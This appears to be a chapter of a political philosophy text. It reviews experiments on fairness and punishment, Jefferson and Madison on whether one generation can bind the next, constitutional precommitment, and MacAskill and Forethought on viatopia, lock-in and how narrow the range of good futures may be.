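People who choose behind a veil may be looking after themselves. To remove self-interest, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism* (2020), asked 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians to divide money between other people. Each of these "spectators" was assigned a real pair of online workers who had done the same job, one with $6 and the other with nothing, and could move money between them. Some spectators learned that a lottery had decided who got the $6, and others that the more productive worker had received it. A third group also learned of a lottery, but every dollar they gave to the loser cost the winner two.

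The study used the Gini index to measure the inequality that spectators left between workers. Here the index runs from 0, when shares are equal, to 1, when one worker gets everything. American spectators left an average Gini of 0.43, and Norwegians 0.24. In both countries, spectators accepted much more inequality when it reflected productivity, but making redistribution costly hardly changed their choices.

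Almås and colleagues sort fairness views into three types. *Egalitarians* share equally even when one worker did better, *meritocrats* accept inequality that reflects performance but not luck, and *libertarians* accept inequality from either source. Each spectator saw only one kind of case, so the researchers estimated the share of meritocrats by subtracting the share of spectators who accepted inequality based on luck from the share who accepted inequality based on performance. The estimates were 37.5% in the United States and 42.5% in Norway. The two countries differed mainly because the United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians. Conservatives accepted more inequality than others in both countries, but this gap was smaller than the gap between the countries.

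The same research group, with Erik Sørensen, then ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Their working paper, *Fairness Across the World*, came out in 2025, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in September 2026. The table gives the options and worldwide averages from the working paper, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports them.

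| Why one worker had $6 and the other nothing | Ways to divide the money | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | $6 and $0, $4.50 and $1.50, or $3 each | 0.366 |
| Better performance | The same | 0.678 |
| Lottery, with costly redistribution | $6 and $0, $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 each | 0.417 |

Spectators accepted 85% more inequality when it came from performance instead of luck, but only 14% more when redistribution was costly. In the costly case, splitting the money equally destroys a third of it. A few dollars probably matter about as much to one online worker as to another, so a spectator who cared only about total welfare would not redistribute the $6. Many people evidently give up some total welfare for fairness when the loss is small, though they might be less willing to give up a third of their country's income.

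People in different countries disagree most about inequality from luck. Norwegians left the least inequality in place and the Chinese the most, and the libertarian view was most common in China and India, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that most people in those two countries opposed redistributing gains from chance. An earlier review of the data, *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), reports that people outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accepted more inequality from luck but less from performance than people in member countries.

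The reasons for these differences are uncertain. In a follow-up study of how adults divide rewards between children, people in Shanghai were more likely than Norwegians to think it important for children to learn that life isn't always fair, and those who held this view more strongly accepted more inequality (NHH's *Fair or Unfair?*). Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, points out that some cultures have no concept of luck because they see a meaning in everything that happens. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Gaus mentions that among the Machiguenga of Peru, players who received low offers seemed to think it was simply bad luck that they weren't the one proposing.

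People who accept merit as a basis for rewards don't always want rewards in proportion to work. In earlier experiments that the 2022 review describes, students in Los Angeles mostly divided earnings in proportion to what each person had produced. But NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Takes-All Competitions* (2026) reports two experiments with more than 7,000 Americans, which found that people widely accept extreme inequality even when the winner does only slightly better than the runner-up. People may care as much about how a contest is set up as about how well each competitor did.

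These results favour Gaus over Hayek about our instincts. People all over the world let some strangers have more than others, and the large differences between countries suggest that culture shapes people's sense of fairness. But a different version of Hayek's worry remains. Hayek insisted that market incomes depend on luck as well as merit, and *Fairness Across the World* finds that people generally believe luck plays the greater role in creating inequality. A meritocrat who shares that belief has good reason to object to what markets produce.

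### Making people give

A spectator who lets a lottery stand may think the lottery was fair without caring much about anyone's freedom. Experiments on control bear more directly on liberty. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) paired students, here called a worker and an employer. The worker had 120 points and could give any number of them to the employer, who received two points for each one. Before the worker decided, the employer could leave the choice open or require a minimum gift. In three versions of the experiment, with 418 participants in total, the minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points.

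A purely selfish employer who expects selfish workers should always impose a minimum gift. But most workers gave less when the employer imposed a minimum of 5 or 10 points. With a minimum of 10, the average gift fell from about 23 points to about 17.5. Most employers expected this reaction and set no minimum. With a minimum of 20, the extra points from selfish workers roughly made up for the smaller gifts from generous ones.

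The effect disappeared when the rules of the experiment, rather than the employer, set the minimum. Workers had the same options either way, so they can't have been reacting only to having fewer options. They seem to have resented the employer's distrust. This doesn't show that they wanted non-domination in Pettit's sense. In the main experiment, every employer could impose a minimum, and workers were generous to those who chose not to. Pettit would say these workers were still dominated, because their employers could have imposed one.

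The size of the effect is also in doubt. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 three times, with 364 students in Jena and Trento. Some workers again gave less under control, but the loss was mostly small and rarely outweighed what the minimum gained from selfish workers. Yet when the same students answered questions about imaginary jobs, they said control would make them less motivated, much as the original participants had. Another 228 students then played the game for a flat fee, so generosity cost them nothing, and control did more harm than good. People may object to control more strongly when they describe their feelings than when they have money at stake.

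### Choosing to live under sanctions

People sometimes choose to live under sanctions. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach studied this in "The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions" (2006). In each of 30 rounds, 84 students in Germany chose between two communities. Each member received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into the community's common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among its members. In a community of four, a member got back only 0.4 tokens for each token contributed, but all four ended up with 32 tokens if they contributed everything.

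In one community, members could also reward or punish one another after seeing what each had contributed. A punishment cost the punisher one token and the target three. Only about a third of the students chose this community at first, but more than 90% were in it by the end. Its members contributed almost everything they had, while contributions in the other community fell to almost nothing. Students could see how people in both communities were doing, and most who switched to the one with sanctions contributed more as soon as they arrived.

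The members enforced the rules themselves, as many users of the forests and fisheries Ostrom studied do, and anyone could leave after each round. A follower of Nozick can therefore welcome the result as a case of people freely joining a strict community. But it fits less well with the view that free people will choose the least coercive arrangement.

People sometimes also punish those who cooperate. In "Antisocial Punishment Across Societies" (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 participants, mostly students, in 16 cities. Participants played in groups of four that they could not leave, and could punish each other in some rounds. In Boston, participants mostly punished people who had contributed less than they had. In Athens and Muscat, many also punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, perhaps in revenge for earlier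 punishments. With punishment available, the average contribution ranged from 5.7 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston.

Students punished contributors more often in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms against things like tax evasion. The study can't show what caused this, and students in one city don't represent a whole country. But the results suggest that the German students' success depended on how they used the power to punish as well as on having it, and that strong reciprocity may not work the same way everywhere. Contributors in Athens had no court to appeal to and no rule limiting what others could punish them for, so a republican would want both in place before anyone had the power to punish.

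### Why a majority's choice doesn't settle what is just

No one in these experiments was asked to give up a basic liberty in return for wealth or equality. The workers lost at most the option of giving fewer than 20 points, and the German students risked a few tokens. Hart wondered whether people might accept authoritarian government in exchange for prosperity, but researchers can hardly test this by permanently taking away participants' right to vote. We can therefore learn much more from these experiments about how people weigh welfare against fairness than about how they weigh either against liberty.

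Frohlich and Oppenheimer think that experiments can help discover what is just. They accept that near-consensus isn't enough, and argue that a choice has ethical weight only if people made it impartially. So they checked whether students' backgrounds explained what their groups chose. Polish and North American students differed in age, ambitions and attitudes to risk, but under comparable conditions nine of the 12 Polish groups that reached agreement chose a floor, as did all 14 North American groups.

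That is some evidence of impartiality within the group. But impartial people can still be wrong about the facts, such as how much a high floor would discourage work, and can overlook the needs of people outside the group, such as those too ill to work.

The study of 60 countries raises a more serious problem for the view that the choice of an impartial majority makes a division just. Its spectators had no money at stake, yet most Norwegians split a lottery prize between two workers, while most people in China left it with the winner. On this view, leaving the same prize with the same worker would be unjust when Norwegians judged it and just when Chinese people did. Someone who thinks justice is relative to a society might accept this, but would then have to say that people who opposed slavery when most of their society supported it were wrong about justice.

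What people consider fair still matters a great deal in practice. Beinhocker (2022), in *Fair Social Contracts and the Foundations of Large-Scale Collaboration*, argues that people who think the terms are unfair will withdraw their cooperation or even try to wreck it, while acknowledging that their intuitions about fairness need not lead to just arrangements. Fehr and Wu (2026), in *An agenda for real-world fairness*, give examples from outside the laboratory, such as workers who put in less effort after a pay cut they consider unfair. Even if Rawls was right about the difference principle, a society might find a guaranteed floor easier to maintain, because many more people would support it.

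## Whether to settle the order now or keep it open

An income floor that most people support today will also govern their grandchildren, who never voted for it. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson wrote that hardly anyone had asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, and he answered that it does not.

### The earth belongs to the living

Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, which means that they may use it and enjoy what it produces while they are alive. His argument runs roughly as follows:

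1. People's rights over land end when they die, so nobody has a natural right to make the next occupant pay their debts.
2. A generation has no more rights than its members have between them, so it can't bind the next generation either.
3. Generations overlap, so a decision lapses when most of the adults who were alive to make it have died. Using a French table of deaths, Jefferson put this at 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years.
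4. Every public debt, law and constitution therefore expires after 19 years.

Jefferson imagined that Louis XV's generation had borrowed money from Genoa, promising to pay no interest for 19 years and more than 12% a year forever after. In his example, they squandered the money on food and drink. He thought their descendants would owe the lenders nothing.

Jefferson thought the living are freer when laws expire than when they must repeal them, because bribery, factions and unequal representation can stop a repeal that most people want.

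Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) that the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and that people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. He added that a debt may have paid for a war that saved the unborn from conquest, and that 19 years may be too short a time to repay it. He also feared that as the laws neared expiry, property would lose value because nobody could be sure of keeping it, and that supporters of the old laws might fight those who wanted new ones.

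Madison also found a gap in Jefferson's theory, which let a majority bind everyone else for 19 years. Madison thought majorities get that right from an agreement, not from nature, and people who come of age later have never expressly agreed to it. If silence can't count as consent, each of them would have to accept majority rule before any vote could bind them. This is a good objection, but silence is weak evidence of consent when people can't easily change the law or leave. Madison still valued Jefferson's principle as a curb on unjust burdens.

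A society can review its constitution without letting it lapse. Fourteen American states regularly ask voters whether to call a constitutional convention, and the existing constitution stays in force if they say no. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of national constitutions last more than 19 years. Their *Conclusion* reports that countries with lasting constitutions tend to be richer and more democratic, although replacing a constitution from time to time also seems to have some benefits. The link with wealth is weak evidence for Madison, since wealth may help constitutions last rather than the reverse.

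### Rules that make decisions possible

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can fit with a constitution deliberately made hard to change. According to Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes's main point is that a group can't decide anything together until it has a procedure for deciding. If the losers of every vote could reopen the question of how to vote, no decision would stand. People who entrench a procedure therefore give later generations a power to decide together that they would otherwise lack.

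Holmes took a similar idea from Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century defender of absolute monarchy. Bodin advised the king not to punish heretics, because the attempt would fail and provoke rebellion. A king who limited himself would therefore end up with more power. In a review of Holmes's 1995 book *Passions and Constraint*, St. John finds Holmes's argument partly successful but thinks he is wrong to deny any real tension between democracy and limits on the majority.

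The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that choosing a procedure is different from ruling out particular decisions. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew the sirens' song would take away his judgement. But a later majority that disagrees with the founders can still judge for itself, and the founders' opinion has no better claim to be the community's real one. Ulysses also gave his sailors exact orders, whereas judges have to interpret abstract principles.

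Kis accepts both differences but replies that even rational, public-spirited people have reason to entrench a procedure if it is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions. That is a plausible defence of regular elections and a free press, but people can disagree about which procedures meet this test, and the living may have learned something the founders didn't know. Holmes's argument shows that a society needs some settled procedure, but it gives much less support to entrenching a particular tax rate or a state religion.

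### Utopias, repairs and waystations

People who want to improve the distant future also have to decide how much of it to plan. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued against planning a whole ideal society. He recommended *piecemeal engineering*, which means finding the most urgent evils and fighting them one at a time. It is easier for people to agree that hunger is bad than to agree on what a perfect society would be like. A small reform is also easier to assess and undo. When planners change everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result, and rulers who are fully committed to the plan have reason to silence complaints.

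In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) agrees that committing now to one vision of the ideal would be a great mistake. But he thinks people need more direction than Popper offers, especially if superintelligent AI brings many huge problems at once. He proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be, much as lost travellers might climb to higher ground before choosing a route. One version is the *long reflection*, in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then takes its time working out what the most flourishing society would be.

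MacAskill suggests that viatopia would have four features:

- The risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe is very low.
- Many different moral views can flourish.
- Many possible futures are still open.
- People make major decisions through thoughtful, reflective processes.

He has since added other examples, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He models part of this list on Rawls's primary goods, because a society could use such things whatever its aims.

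Viatopia already assumes a good deal of liberty, since moral views can't flourish where people aren't free to express them or live by them. It also assumes some common benefit, because peace, trade and safety from catastrophe help nearly everyone. It assumes much less about fairness. Rawls listed primary goods to ask how people should share them, but MacAskill's list describes what the society has as a whole. A rich and peaceful country could debate its future carefully while a hereditary class owned most of the land. Philosophers in the republican tradition would also want to know whether everyone has an equal say in the reflective decisions or whether a wise council makes them.

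The list isn't neutral between ideals either. Some religious communities think abundance and constant questioning destroy the life they value, so they would lose something important on the way to viatopia.

### Why one flaw might lose most of the value

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's main reason for not fixing an ideal now is that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible, as they argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They ask readers to imagine a *common-sense utopia* in which a hundred billion people live happy, free and peaceful lives. This world might still have a serious flaw that its inhabitants don't notice. They might, for instance, own digital minds that deserve better treatment. But giving those minds full voting rights could also be a disaster if they soon outnumbered humans and human values mattered in some special way.

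Forethought suggests treating the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. The table compares three invented futures with five factors each.

| Future | Scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good in every way | 0.9 on all five | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| One serious flaw | 0.9 on four, 0.1 on one | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Fairly good in every way | 0.7 on all five | 0.70 | 0.17 |

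The flawed future has a higher average score than the fairly good one but less than half its value. If each factor is independent and equally likely to have any score from 0 to 1, the expected value of the future is about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. Fewer than one in a thousand are worth more than 0.5.

The model's results depend heavily on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to get one factor right may be more likely to get the others right. If all five scores rose and fell together, the expected value would be about 0.17, and 13% of futures would be worth more than 0.5. If people add the factors instead of multiplying them, one flaw does far less damage. The model therefore illustrates how a single mistake could greatly reduce the value of the future, but it can't establish how much value real mistakes would remove.

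### Why reflection may not bring agreement

It matters less that a good future is a narrow target if people will eventually identify it and aim for it. Forethought doubts that they will, even with superintelligent advisers. People agree today that health and wealth are good partly because these help with almost any goal, so their agreement may not last as they become able to do much more. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants would both cure malaria. But if they could design whole lives, the first might create beings in undifferentiated bliss, and the second might see little value in those lives.

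Past moral progress doesn't settle whether to keep the order open. Many groups that suffered injustice won better treatment by protesting and persuading others. Chickens can't do that, and people may create digital servants that never complain. Modern people also approve of how values have changed because their own values are the result.

Forethought then considers whether there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there aren't, people can reflect without making any mistake and still reach different conclusions, because they start from different intuitions and ideas about how to reflect. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure could disagree about which experiences are best. Many people may not want to follow their reflections at all. They may choose AI advisers who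 share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers.

MacAskill has made personal estimates, which nobody can test, of how much of its possible value the future would achieve on average if humanity survives. He once thought it would be less than 1%. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after considering these arguments, including the prospects for moral trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis.

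If Forethought is right about reflection, a long reflection probably won't end in agreement, and groups that still disagree will have to compromise. In that case, viatopia is more like preparation for a negotiation than a search for the right answer. Fairness then matters from the start, because the result depends on what each group has to bargain with.

### Are most good futures close to failures?

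These percentages measure value by gambles, as Harsanyi's utilities do, with extinction at 0 and one of the best feasible futures at 1. So anyone who values common-sense utopia at 0.1 should trade it for an 11% chance of one of those best futures and an 89% chance of extinction. Most people would surely refuse. Forethought admits that its thesis isn't intuitively obvious when put this way.

On some views, value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. A civilisation confined to the Milky Way would then achieve at most one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On such views, a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

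People can avoid this by holding that value has an upper limit, which a happy solar system might nearly reach. Forethought replies that most views with a limit are demanding too. Some apply separate limits to good and bad things. A vast civilisation would easily reach the limit for good things, but a tiny fraction of its resources (one part in 10²² in Forethought's model) could produce enough bad things to cancel most of that value. Views that subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit can be more forgiving, but Forethought considers them implausible.

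This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a complete formula. But a person doesn't need a formula for the value of galaxies to be confident that common-sense utopia would achieve most of what matters, just as Crowder's judge doesn't need a general rule to put justice before loyalty. Forethought also accepts that some reasonable moral views provide no way to assign such numbers.

Whether to prioritize humanity's survival or improve the future it would have if it survived depends heavily on how good that future would otherwise be. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that a surviving future would achieve 10% of its potential. Removing every risk to survival would then add 2% of the best future's value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%. If a surviving future would instead achieve 80% of its potential, either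 change would add 16%.

The case for keeping options open holds even with higher estimates. Earlier generations were often sure that slavery or the subjection of women was right, which is reason enough not to make today's ideals permanent.

### Would steady improvement do as well?

A follower of Popper can point out that reformers already work on war, poverty and dangerous technology, so it is unclear what viatopia adds. MacAskill answers that people need a way to set priorities. For example, they may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser and safer first. A reformer who looks only for the most urgent evil might choose the cures and overlook a risk of irreversible harm.

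Piecemeal reform depends on people noticing mistakes and being able to reverse them. It works well for school timetables and most taxes, but badly if the victims can't complain or if the first settlers of other star systems claim them permanently. According to Gaus's landscape argument, a series of improvements can also end at an arrangement that no small change would improve, even though better ones exist. A follower of Popper could accept all this and treat irreversible mistakes as the most urgent evils. Popper's approach and MacAskill's would then recommend nearly the same things, although MacAskill would still ask more often where a reform leads.

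### Can a society lock in its openness?

*Lock-in* means that a society's values or institutions have become very hard to change. Forethought worries about early lock-in, where today's decision-makers close off the best futures before anyone has recognised them. But viatopia itself has to be stable, because the options would not stay open for long if a majority, an army or a company could overturn it at any time. Preventing that takes strong institutions, and an institution that nobody can resist, such as Bostrom's singleton, can be very dangerous.

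MacAskill lists "explicitly temporary commitments", which resemble Jefferson's expiring laws, as one way to keep options open. A temporary commitment works only if people can still change course when it expires. Suppose North and South agree that North can farm an empty valley for 19 years, and that they will then decide its future together. By then North may have built three towns there, and South would need an army to get the valley back. A better agreement might forbid permanent buildings, but someone would have to enforce that too.

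Some options are worth closing. Nobody gains anything of value from keeping open the possibility of bringing back slavery. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would affect its principles of human dignity and democracy, and this probably leaves later Germans freer to choose than they would be without it. Holmes's argument supports such rules when they protect people's ability to object, organise and vote, but it does not support making a particular division of wealth permanent.

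A society that decides to wait still needs some arrangement in the meantime. If North and South keep separate rule while they reflect, North will be much better off than South and so able to reflect for much longer. South could reasonably refuse to wait unless North shared some of its wealth during the delay.
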